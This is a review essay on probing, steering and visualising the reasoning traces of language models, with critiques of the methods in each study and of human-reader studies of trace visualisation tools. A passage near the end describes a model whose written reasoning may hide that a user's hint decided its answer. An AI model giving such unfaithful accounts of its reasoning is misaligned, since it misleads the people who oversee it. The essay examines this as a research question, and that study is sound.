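Sun and colleagues studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and one trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The models solved grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 500 harder ones (MATH-500). Each solution had a marker before each step and another before the final answer. Sun and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before each marker at every layer, so a four-step solution gives five states per layer.

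They ran t-SNE on the instruction-tuned model's states and coloured the points by step number. The colours were heavily mixed in the early layers but formed distinct regions in the deeper ones. To check this without t-SNE, they trained a probe for each step number to distinguish that step's states from all the others. The probe for step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer in all three models. For step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at the first layer and passed 90% only after layer 6.

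Probes trained on one model usually scored above 90% on another, and the lowest score was 87%. The table shows how probes trained on formatted GSM8K answers performed elsewhere, using the best layer for each.

| State just before | MATH-500 | MMLU | GSM8K, free-form answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Step 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Step 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Step 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
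| Step 5 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answer marker | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

In free-form answers that did not use the "Step" format at all, the best accuracies were at least 84%.

These results narrow the criticism of t-SNE, because a static plot can show temporal order when the states encode it and the points are coloured by order. t-SNE's lack of access to the step numbers is even an advantage here, since a time-aware projection might have created the regions by favouring orderly paths. Still, five or so regions are much easier to distinguish than the hundreds of steps in an average olympiad trace.

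### Reasoning stage or position

Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes detect real progress in reasoning. The step 1 result is weak evidence for this, because the state just before "Step 1" normally comes at the end of the prompt, before the model has reasoned. The probe only has to recognise the end of the prompt, which explains why it works even at the first layer.

Accuracy can also overstate how well a probe detects one step among many. If every answer had five steps and an answer marker, a probe that always predicted "not step 3" would be right 83% of the time. The free-form results for steps 2 to 4 are therefore less impressive than they look, unless the accuracy weights both classes equally.

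The transfer of probes between models suggests that the geometry follows absolute position. The median answer has four steps in the instruction-tuned model and six in the base model, so step 4 is typically the last step in the former and two steps from the end in the latter. A probe for step 4 trained on the instruction-tuned model was still 95% accurate on the base model. Sun and colleagues see this as evidence that the geometry follows progress instead of absolute position, but a probe that followed progress should have confused step 4 with step 6. Control probes trained on shuffled step labels reached only 59% accuracy. This rules out probes that merely fit noise, but it doesn't distinguish progress from position.

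*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses probes to estimate how much of a trace has passed, but warns that they may partly detect the token's position and the expected length of the trace.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) provides better evidence that hidden states contain more than position. It labels the operations in a trace, such as extracting information or giving the final answer, and compares two classifiers that predict them. One uses only which of 50 equal intervals of the trace a token falls in, and the other uses hidden states. Position alone was informative, but hidden states predicted every operation better in all three models. A similar test of Sun and colleagues' data would compare states that have the same step number but come from different stages of an answer, such as the third step of a three-step answer and the third step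 of a seven-step one.

### Predicting wrong answers

Correct and incorrect solutions began with moves of almost the same length and differed later. Sun and colleagues measured these average distances in the last layer of the instruction-tuned model:

| Move | Correct | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

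They then trained classifiers to predict whether the final answer would be correct, and measured them by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Classifiers using features from the first two or three steps averaged between 0.61 and 0.63 across layers. Those using late features averaged 0.83, with a peak of 0.87 at layer 29 in one run. The next table gives the best layer for each method, averaged over three runs.

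| What the classifier uses | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Number of steps | 0.649 |
| The model's output probabilities at step boundaries | 0.765 |
| Final state plus the last move | 0.853 |
| Final state alone | 0.859 |

The late features still scored 0.847 on a sample balanced for length, so length is not the main explanation. But the last two rows show that adding the last move to the final state gave no improvement, which undercuts the claim that correctness depends on how the model reached that state. Order may have shaped the final state, since it depends on all the earlier text, but the classifier doesn't need the path as an input.

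The prediction also comes after the model has finished its last step and has probably already written the number it will give as its answer, although Sun and colleagues describe it as mid-reasoning. The classifier transfers poorly. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU and 0.60 on free-form GSM8K answers. The last figure is lower than the score from counting steps on the formatted answers.

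### Steering towards an average correct path

Interventions can show whether hidden states affect the answer. Sun and colleagues first used the classifier to decide when to interrupt the model. Adding "Wait, let me double check" before every final answer cut accuracy by 30.5 percentage points. Adding it only to the 12.3% of answers that the classifier flagged reduced the loss to 0.7 points. The best insertion, a new "Step" marker, raised accuracy by 0.9 points when used only on flagged answers. It corrected 26 of the 90 flagged answers that were wrong and made 14 right ones wrong.

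The second intervention acts on the path itself:

1. Average the states of correct training solutions at each step number. These averages form the ideal trajectory.
2. At each step of a new solution, measure the distance from the state to the average for that step, and add up the distances so far.
3. If either number is above a threshold, push the state towards the average along the 32 main directions of variation.

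Sun and colleagues report the results by the original number of steps. The numbers of questions below are the smallest that fit their percentages.

| Steps | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99 | 95.96% | 95.96% | 0 |
| 3 | 311 | 89.71% | 89.71% | 0 |
| 4 | 333 | 85.89% | 84.68% | −4 |
| 5 | 235 | 82.13% | 82.13% | 0 |
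| 6 | 171 | 75.44% | 83.04% | +13 |
| 7 | 65 | 67.69% | 75.38% | +5 |
| 8 | 31 | 77.42% | 74.19% | −1 |

Across all 1,245 questions, steering added only 13 correct answers, or about one percentage point, although the gains for six and seven steps were 7.6 and 7.7 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that steering works best on long solutions. The eight-step result doesn't fit that pattern, but one question is too little evidence against it.

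Steering gives evidence that these states influence the answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their order. Steering might help because it moves the model towards correct solutions in general. Pushing states towards the average for the wrong step number, or towards one average for all steps, would test this.

Sun and colleagues could also lengthen the reasoning by pushing states away from the region before the final answer, or shorten it by pushing them towards that region. Gentle pushes changed accuracy by only about one point, but strong ones caused the model to fall into repetitive loops.

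### Order across layers

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether order helps predict correctness. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a question with one candidate answer at a time and recorded how each layer changed each token's hidden state. They put these changes into one sequence, with all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on. An LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in order, learned to judge from these changes whether the candidate was correct.

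The comparison classifier processes each change separately and averages the results, so it ignores order. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the training dataset's test questions and on eight other datasets.

| Trained on | Same dataset, ordered | Same dataset, unordered | Other datasets, ordered | Other datasets, unordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.2 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
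| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 89.9 | 76.3 | 72.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 90.8 | 89.0 | 76.8 | 72.7 |

The ordered classifier did better on new datasets in all three cases, by 4 to 6 points. This is encouraging evidence that order carries information, but the two classifiers also differ in design. Retraining the LSTM on shuffled changes would separate the effect of order from the effect of using an LSTM.

Most of the useful order seems to be across layers. When Damirchi and colleagues trained on ARC-Easy and followed only the last token through all the layers, accuracy on other datasets was 76.1%, almost the same as with the full sequence. Following all the tokens at a single layer gave 70.8%, slightly below an ordinary probe's 71.0%. With ARC-Challenge, the full sequence did help, reaching 79.3% against 73.7% for the last token and 70.4% for the single layer.

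The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. This gap needs explaining before anyone relies on these averages, because BoolQ alone accounts for more than half of the ARC-Challenge model's average lead over an ordinary probe on new datasets.

Damirchi and colleagues also tried simple measures of the path, including speed, acceleration, curvature and length. Speed did best, but none worked consistently across datasets. They studied only candidate answers supplied to the model and left the model's own multi-step reasoning to future work.

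### Change over time and the length of the answer

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, do study reasoning that models generate themselves. Their score, StALT, measures how much the hidden states change from one token to the next:

StALT = average over tokens t of Σₗ W(t, l) · ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

Here h(t, l) is the hidden state for token t at layer l. The weights W sum to 1 for each token and grow exponentially with the size of each layer's change to that token's vector. A layer whose change is larger than another's by 3 gets about 20 times the weight.

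The score depends on order only through which states are next to each other, so a trace with all its large changes at the start can have the same score as one with all of them at the end.

Correct traces generally had higher scores in reasoning models, especially on mathematics. But correct traces were also shorter, so Furuya and Tanimura compared StALT with token count. The table shows the ROC-AUC of each, averaged over five reasoning models. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

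| Score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer tokens | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| StALT | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Change between tokens, all layers equal | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Counting tokens predicts correctness as well as StALT or slightly better, and it needs no access to hidden states. For two models without reasoning training, StALT averaged 0.55 on MATH-500, while the token count averaged 0.72. In a check of one model, Qwen3-4B, on MATH-500, StALT still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, so it probably contains some information that length does not.

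Furuya and Tanimura also changed how much Qwen3-4B had to reason. The score rose when they switched on its thinking mode, which also made its answers much longer. Putting worked reasoning in the prompt lowered the score for both correct and incorrect answers. When they supplied the full reasoning, the overall average returned almost to its starting point despite the decline within each group, because more answers were correct and correct answers score higher.

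### Paths through an image

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* tracks how a model uses an image. For each reasoning step, it estimates how much less probable the text would become if the model could not see a given region. The estimates for all the regions form a vector, and the vectors from successive steps form a path.

Paths that ended in wrong answers were less direct. In Qwen3-VL, the average tortuosity (path length divided by the distance from start to end) was 13.7 for correct answers and 25.4 for incorrect ones. The three other models gave similar results. The groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 12.0 and 26.1. After 30% of the reasoning, tortuosity predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.69.

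Trace length could account for part of the difference. The tortuosity of a random walk grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so incorrect traces would have to be about 3.4 times as long as correct ones to produce the whole gap. Comparing traces with the same number of steps would show how much of the gap is not due to length. The score is also difficult to use as an early warning, because nobody knows when a trace is 30% complete until it ends.

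The study also separates two kinds of failure on questions about whether an object is in a picture. When the model hallucinated an object, its reliance on the image stayed concentrated on a few regions, whereas in other reasoning failures it was more spread out. Tortuosity was higher in both kinds of failure (8.0 and 9.4) than in correct answers (5.6). Average concentration therefore distinguishes the two failures best, and it doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

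### Latent traces with almost the same shape

Path shape was much less useful in a study of latent reasoning. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, trained GPT-2 with COCONUT to produce six latent vectors per GSM8K problem. They sampled different paths for the same problem by randomly switching off parts of the network. A single sample was correct for 31.1% of the problems, and at least one of 32 samples was correct for 44.4%. Recognising the correct paths could therefore have raised accuracy by up to 13 points, but the best reward model they trained raised it by only 2.3.

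To find out why, they compared the shapes of correct and incorrect paths. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

| Measure | Correct | Incorrect | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average spread around the centre | 19.81 | 19.39 | 0.17 |
| Total turning, in radians | 9.32 | 9.38 | −0.10 |
| Similarity of consecutive states | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
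| Straightness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The largest effect, 0.17, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55 if both groups are normally distributed with equal variance. It is also the only statistically significant effect. It comes from the spread of the six vectors, the only measure in the table that ignores order, since shuffling the vectors would leave it unchanged.

Two larger effects appeared among traces in which the reward model had judged every step correctly, with effect sizes of 1.14 for spread and −0.97 for the similarity of consecutive states. But this subset contains only traces that a classifier trained on the same kind of vectors had already judged correctly, so it should look easier to separate. The p-values of 0.022 and 0.049 are also weak evidence after 12 tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct paths in this subset are more concentrated, although by their definition the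 higher spread value means they are more spread out.

COCONUT's design may have hidden a real difference in shape. The model used two vectors for each reasoning step, and the t-SNE plot showed two clusters, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the first and second vector of each pair. A path that makes five equal moves back and forth between two places ends one move from its start, so its straightness is 0.20, close to the measured values. Unrelated vectors would also give 0.20, but their path would turn by about 120 degrees at each step, and the measured average was 134. The alternation may therefore dominate the shape of every path, right or wrong. Subtracting the average of each vector position before measuring would remove the alternation.

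It is also unclear how much the latent vectors matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced them entirely with noise, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in five attempts fell from 39.2% to 12.6%, but not to zero. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines such doubts with control models, one of which keeps COCONUT's training stages but replaces the hidden states it feeds back with learned placeholders. If a pattern also appears in that model, feeding back hidden states can't be its cause.

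### Predicting the next state

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares ordered and shuffled reasoning, but it predicts the next hidden state instead of the answer. The paper takes one hidden state per sentence, compresses it, and fits a model that switches between a few regimes, each with its own linear rule for the next state. This model predicted the next state better than a single linear rule when the sentences were in order, but worse than the single rule when they were shuffled.

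This is good evidence that the order of the states has structure, but the test is not demanding, because even a gradual change of topic would make the next state easier to predict. The method also learns to compress by placing neighbouring sentences close together, which favours smooth sequences. Harrasse and colleagues checked this by training on pairs of non-adjacent sentences, and the differences between reasoning models and base models remained.

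They also describe swapping the regimes as a causal intervention. The swap made the next-state predictions less accurate, but it changed only the fitted model, not the language model's reasoning. A more practical test used the regimes to drop partial traces that looked likely to fail. This filtering beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 12.5 points. Repeating the test with regimes fitted to shuffled traces would show how much of the gain comes from order.

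*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that shuffling the lines of a finished reasoning trace hardly reduced a model's accuracy at extracting the answer from it. The shuffled traces also worked far better than random tokens or no trace at all. This seems to contradict the importance of order, but extracting an answer is different from working one out. A model can still read an intermediate result in the wrong place, but the model that wrote it may have needed the previous lines first.

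### Correct answers and difficult questions

The shape of a correct path differs between studies. Sun and colleagues found that the final moves between hidden states were longer in correct solutions, and Furuya and Tanimura found larger changes between tokens in correct traces. In the visual attribution study, correct paths were shorter and straighter. These results can all be true because the vectors represent different things, but they show that good reasoning does not always follow a short, smooth path.

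The findings on timing are more consistent. Sun and colleagues, like Furuya and Tanimura, found the clearest differences near the end of the reasoning. Early prediction is weaker, with an AUC of 0.63 from the first move in Sun and colleagues' study and 0.69 at 30% of the reasoning in the visual study.

Even a strong correlation between shape and correctness could come entirely from question difficulty. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with a tortuosity of 10 and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard questions with a tortuosity of 20 and gets 50 right. Within each group, tortuosity is the same for every answer, so it can't predict which are correct. Across all 200 questions, tortuosity predicts failure with an AUC of 0.74, higher than the 0.69 in the visual study.

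Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question would remove this problem, but it would not show that the shape affects the answer. An arithmetic mistake may cause a model to wander because the model's results no longer fit together. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the test problems, its accuracy rose slightly while its score on the path measure, StALT, steadily fell.

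## Studies with human readers: timelines, trees and raw text

A measure can predict a model's answers without helping anyone understand its reasoning, so visualisations also need tests with human readers. Several studies have tested tools that lay out the text of a single trace as a timeline, tree or graph. These tools don't project vectors, so they avoid the distortions of t-SNE. Readers mostly did better with them than with plain text, but it isn't clear that seeing the order of the steps was the reason. None of the studies tested a projected trajectory or a density landscape.

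### How ReTrace draws a trace

ReTrace, the tool by Felder and Miller, works on one trace from DeepSeek-R1 at a time. It splits the text at every line break and numbers the pieces. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then sorts the pieces into phases and subphases:

| Phase | Subphases |
| --- | --- |
| Problem definition | Rephrase the problem, define the goal |
| Initial solution | Work through the problem, give a first answer, check that it is plausible |
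| Refinement and verification (optional) | Pause to rethink, correct, re-examine, try an alternative, abandon an approach |
| Final answer | State confidence, prepare the output |

Gemini also writes a short summary of each phase and subphase. Readers start from these summaries and click through to the original text.

ReTrace can draw the result in two ways. The "space-filling nodes" view divides the screen into four coloured blocks, one for each phase, and clicking a block enlarges it to show its subphases. The "sequential timeline" places the phases from left to right along a bar, with each section's length proportional to its number of steps.

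Felder and Miller describe a trade-off between the nodes and the timeline. The nodes make the hierarchy clear but hide the sequence, and all four blocks start at the same size however many steps they contain. The timeline shows the sequence and the proportions but obscures the hierarchy, and a long phase can squeeze the others into a small part of the screen. In one of their test traces, verification took up 88.3% of the steps, leaving less than 12% of the bar for the other three phases.

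The top level of either view shows little about the order of a particular trace. Each phase must be one unbroken run of steps, and the phases come in a fixed sequence, so nearly every trace goes from definition to solution to refinement to answer. If the model checks its work and then starts again from scratch, the new attempt appears as an "alternative" within the refinement phase, and readers have to open the subphases to see it.

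### ReTrace against raw text

Felder and Miller tested both views on 18 people, 11 of them from computer science or engineering. Each person studied three traces, one as raw text, one as nodes and one as a timeline. The traces covered an arithmetic word problem, a reading question and a logic puzzle, and the format of each trace varied from person to person. In the table, summaries are scored from 0 to 2 and ease from 1 to 7.

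| | Raw text | Nodes | Timeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median score for summarising the model's strategy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| People who identified ways the model verified its answer | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Median error in estimating the share of verification (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| People who judged the model's answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |
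| Median ease of the task | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Median workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| People who preferred this format | 1 | 11 | 6 |

The study concludes that both views improved comprehension, but the evidence is thin. The only comprehension measure with a reported p-value is the estimate of how much of the trace was verification, which people judged more accurately with the nodes than with raw text (p = 0.001). Both views display that share, so people only had to read it off the screen. The improvement in participants' written summaries is better evidence, because two researchers scored them without knowing which format each person had used. But both views also included Gemini's summaries, so the improvement may come from those and not the layout.

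Finding the step where the model became confident is the task that depends most on order, and people did worst on it when using the timeline. With so few people, this could easily be chance. If the people using nodes and timelines had been separate groups, a gap as large as 13 against 8 would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The "right" answer is also debatable. Four people using the visualisations chose a much earlier step, and one of them argued that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase.

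The results for effort are clearer. People rated the timeline significantly easier than raw text, and had a significantly lower workload with the nodes. One participant compared the raw trace to a book without chapters. Neither view saved significant time, perhaps because people spent time exploring the interface.

The study provides little evidence on whether either view helps people catch wrong answers. Nearly everyone judged the answers correctly in all three formats, because the problems were easy to check directly.

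### Finding mistakes in a solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Landscape of Thoughts*, tested whether people could find mistakes. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four formats. Each student checked ten solutions to grade-school problems, and nine of the solutions contained a planted error.

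| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph, read from left to right | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both accuracy measures. According to the abstract, they also led to faster responses, but none of the pairwise differences in time was significant.

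The first column is hard to interpret because nine out of ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group, so a format could raise the score just by making students more suspicious. The second column is much better evidence because a suspicious student would still have to find the step that was wrong.

The graph layout may not have caused the improvement, though. All three interactive formats placed the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each variable its own colour, and plain text had none of these features. The fairest test of the layout is to compare the graph with the interactive text, which shared them, and the differences between those two weren't significant. The solutions were also only four to seven steps long. With hundreds of steps, any advantage of a graph might grow,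 or it might disappear as the graph became too tangled to read.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, better isolated the effect of layout. For each question, they had GPT-5.4 write an argument map, in which arrows connect premises to conclusions and mark support or objection. They then produced a text version from the same map, so both formats had the same content. The 204 participants answered a question, read the argument in one of the two formats and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 arguments defended a wrong answer.

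The graph helped with verbal puzzles, such as working out an order from a list of clues, but made people worse at visual pattern puzzles:

| Effect of the graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following a wrong argument | 14.4 points less often | No significant difference |
| Rejecting a wrong argument and answering correctly | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
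| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the arrows match the logical steps of a verbal puzzle, whereas with a visual puzzle people must look back and forth between the graph and the picture. The benefit for verbal puzzles came from the hard questions.

In both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less, so preferences are weak evidence of understanding, including the preference for ReTrace over raw text. An argument map also isn't a timeline, because its arrows run from reasons to conclusions regardless of which the model wrote first.

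### Trees that readers can edit

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that lets people change a trace before the model gives its final response. GPT-4o divides DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into topics and subtopics, and Hippo draws them as a tree. The nodes appear depth-first, so all of a topic's subtopics appear before the next topic. Hippo pauses when the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as a travel budget. Users can also add, edit, delete or regenerate nodes.

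The order is easy to follow while the tree grows, but a finished tree mainly shows how the topics relate. Returns to an earlier topic are particularly hard to show because each node has only one parent. The model can raise much the same question in several branches, which annoyed early users so much that Pang and colleagues made Hippo stop asking users near-duplicate questions. However, the repetition was also a sign that the model was repeating itself without making progress.

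Sixteen people compared Hippo with an editable text version on two everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can't manage their money. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they could make sense of the reasoning at 6.44 with Hippo and 5.19 with text, and how aware they were of its assumptions at 6.25 with Hippo and 4.69 with text. Hippo didn't significantly change how cautiously they said they read the response, with seven people becoming more cautious and seven less.

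These are all self-ratings. The dilemmas have no correct answers and the study had no comprehension test, so it shows only that people felt they understood the reasoning better, and *Graphionale* gives good reason not to assume that they did. It may matter more that 11 of the 16 participants rarely or never read reasoning traces when they normally use chatbots, because a format that gets people to look at the reasoning at all might be useful even if it is no clearer than text.

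*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) is a web tool that prompts the reasoning model to follow one of six methods and mark up its output accordingly, then draws the marked-up text. It therefore doesn't need a second model to find the structure. It draws chain of thought as a line of boxes, and beam search, which explores several approaches and scores them, as a tree.

The instructions therefore largely determine the shape of the diagram. A model told to produce several branches will do so even if it wouldn't otherwise have considered alternatives. The model also scores its own ideas. In one example, a path scored 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 beats one scored 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 because its total is higher (2.2 against 1.8). Li and colleagues report that the tool reads nearly 100% of correctly formatted output and that about 90% of users managed without help, but they didn't test whether the diagrams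 improve understanding.

### How often the labelling model is wrong

Apart from ReasonGraph, tools of this kind usually depend on a second model to label the text, and that model's mistakes can change what a reader sees. In one of Felder and Miller's own examples, DeepSeek-R1 works out that someone needs $5 more to buy a wallet, then recalculates the sum and rereads the question, and both checks confirm the answer. ReTrace labels both checks "Correction", although nothing needed correcting. A reader who looked only at the labels would think the model had made mistakes and fixed them.

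Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningLens*, provide the best measurements of such errors. Their tool first cuts a trace at words that often signal a change of approach, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". The pieces are called planning units. A language model then builds a hierarchy from them:

- At the upper level, it groups consecutive units into nodes, such as a reasoning step, an intermediate answer or a check. Arrows between the nodes mark forward reasoning, checking or backtracking.
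- At the lower level, it labels the work inside each node as recalling knowledge, carrying out a procedure or stating a result.

In the tool's test data, the graph of one trace about random triangles has eight nodes for more than 30 sections of text, and one node covers 18 of those sections. The backtracking arrows are valuable because they mark returns explicitly. Unlike the state graphs pooled over many traces, this graph also ties every node to its place in one trace.

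Zhang and colleagues tested five labelling models on 130 traces. On average, the models gave 75.0% of the matched nodes the right type, and their graphs scored 69.7 out of 100 for similarity to the reference graphs. If errors were independent, all the nodes in an eight-node graph would have the right type about 10% of the time.

Even these figures may be too high. The score for node types leaves out nodes whose boundaries were too far off to match. GPT-5.4 wrote the reference labels, and people then discarded traces whose labels were unreliable, so the most ambiguous traces probably never entered the test. The five models differed much more at finding errors than on node types, where they all scored between 70.9% and 79.5%. Zhang and colleagues take this narrow range as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the categories overlap and no model can apply them consistently.

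ReasoningLens also searches for errors in the reasoning. In test traces where GPT-5.4 had inserted errors, the best labelling model found 97% of the safety problems but only 48% of the logical errors, and the weakest found 26% of the logical errors. A step the tool leaves unmarked may therefore still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the tool with readers, so we don't know how often people notice a wrong label.

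The usual safeguard is to link every label to the original text, as ReTrace and ReasoningLens do. This works only if people follow the links, but the labels are meant to save them from reading everything. A better safeguard might be to label each trace with two different models and highlight where their labels differ.

### Written reasoning and the cause of an answer

Even a perfectly labelled timeline would show only what the model wrote, which may not be what determined its answer. Suppose a user says that the answer is probably B, and the model writes ten sensible steps that lead to B without mentioning the hint. The timeline would show those steps in the right order, but the hint might have decided the answer before the model wrote the first one.

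People are also poor at judging which parts of a trace matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a reasoning text had influenced a later step. They based the correct answers on counterfactual measurements, which test how the model's output changes when the text is changed. People were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even on questions where most people agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time.

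This problem is especially serious for trees and graphs, because an arrow between two steps can lead readers to think that one led to the other. The labelling model bases its arrows on the text, and nobody has shown that it identifies influence any better than Levy and colleagues' participants, who also relied on the text. Hippo also highlights the parts of the reasoning that relate to each sentence of the response. Pang and colleagues warn that it finds these parts by comparing meanings, so the links don't show what caused the sentence.

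Readers often don't need to know what caused a model's answer, though. They can check the steps of a proof to see if it is valid, whether or not the model relied on them. In *Graphionale*, GPT-5.4 wrote arguments for answers that the researchers had chosen in advance, so the arguments couldn't explain how the model had found those answers. The graphs still helped people reject wrong arguments in verbal puzzles.

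This reply works for checking an argument but not for explaining a model's behaviour. To find out whether a step influenced the answer, someone has to change or remove that step, rerun the model and compare the results. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose an interface for doing this. It would store each exchange on a card with the prompt, the response, any available reasoning, a graph of that reasoning and the user's notes. Users could exclude a passage and continue the conversation on a new branch, leaving the original unchanged for comparison.

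The existing prototype lets people view and navigate the cards, but the editing features are still proposals. Conklin and North point out two difficulties with comparing a model's answers with and without a passage. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change from B to C in one run might have happened anyway, whereas a drop from 18 Bs in 20 runs to 5 in 20 would be strong evidence that the passage mattered. The excluded idea may also remain elsewhere in the conversation, for example in a later summary.

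Access to the reasoning text is another limit. Conklin and North note that DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models return this text, while OpenAI's interface returns only summaries. A timeline made from a summary would follow the summary's order and could leave out the false starts and repetitions that a reader wants to see.

### What hidden states could add for a reader

Plots of hidden states might help with this problem because they come from the computation itself and can contain information that the text lacks. In the example of the hint, the model might already favour B strongly before it writes the first step. Answer probabilities like those behind the time slices of *Landscape of Thoughts* could reveal this if someone also measured them at that point. A plot of text embeddings could not, because it is made from the same words as the timeline.

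A hidden state isn't an explanation either, because its position on a plot can reflect the step number or the wording, and a cluster of wrong answers doesn't show what made them wrong. Establishing a cause requires an intervention, such as steering the states and observing the answer. Most readers also can't interpret a plotted point until they see the text behind it, so a trajectory plot needs something like a timeline beside it.

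Where answer probabilities are available, it may be better to show them on the timeline, for example by colouring each step according to the gap between the two leading answers. Readers would see the order of the steps, their text and the point where one answer became clearly the most probable, without having to interpret distances on a t-SNE plot.

Internal measurements may not help readers. Conklin and North cite a 2026 study in which interpretability tools didn't make agents better at predicting how a model's behaviour would change under different conditions. They therefore propose giving some readers only the transcript and others the transcript with internal measurements, some of them shuffled. If readers did just as well with shuffled measurements, the real ones would not be helping.

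Conklin and North are also comparing their workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows raw reasoning. The comparison uses both correct and incorrect advice and has no results yet. A similar experiment could show whether projected trajectories help. One group would get the text and a trajectory plot, another the text and a timeline, and a third the text alone. All three would answer questions that depend on order, such as whether the model returned to an idea it had dropped.
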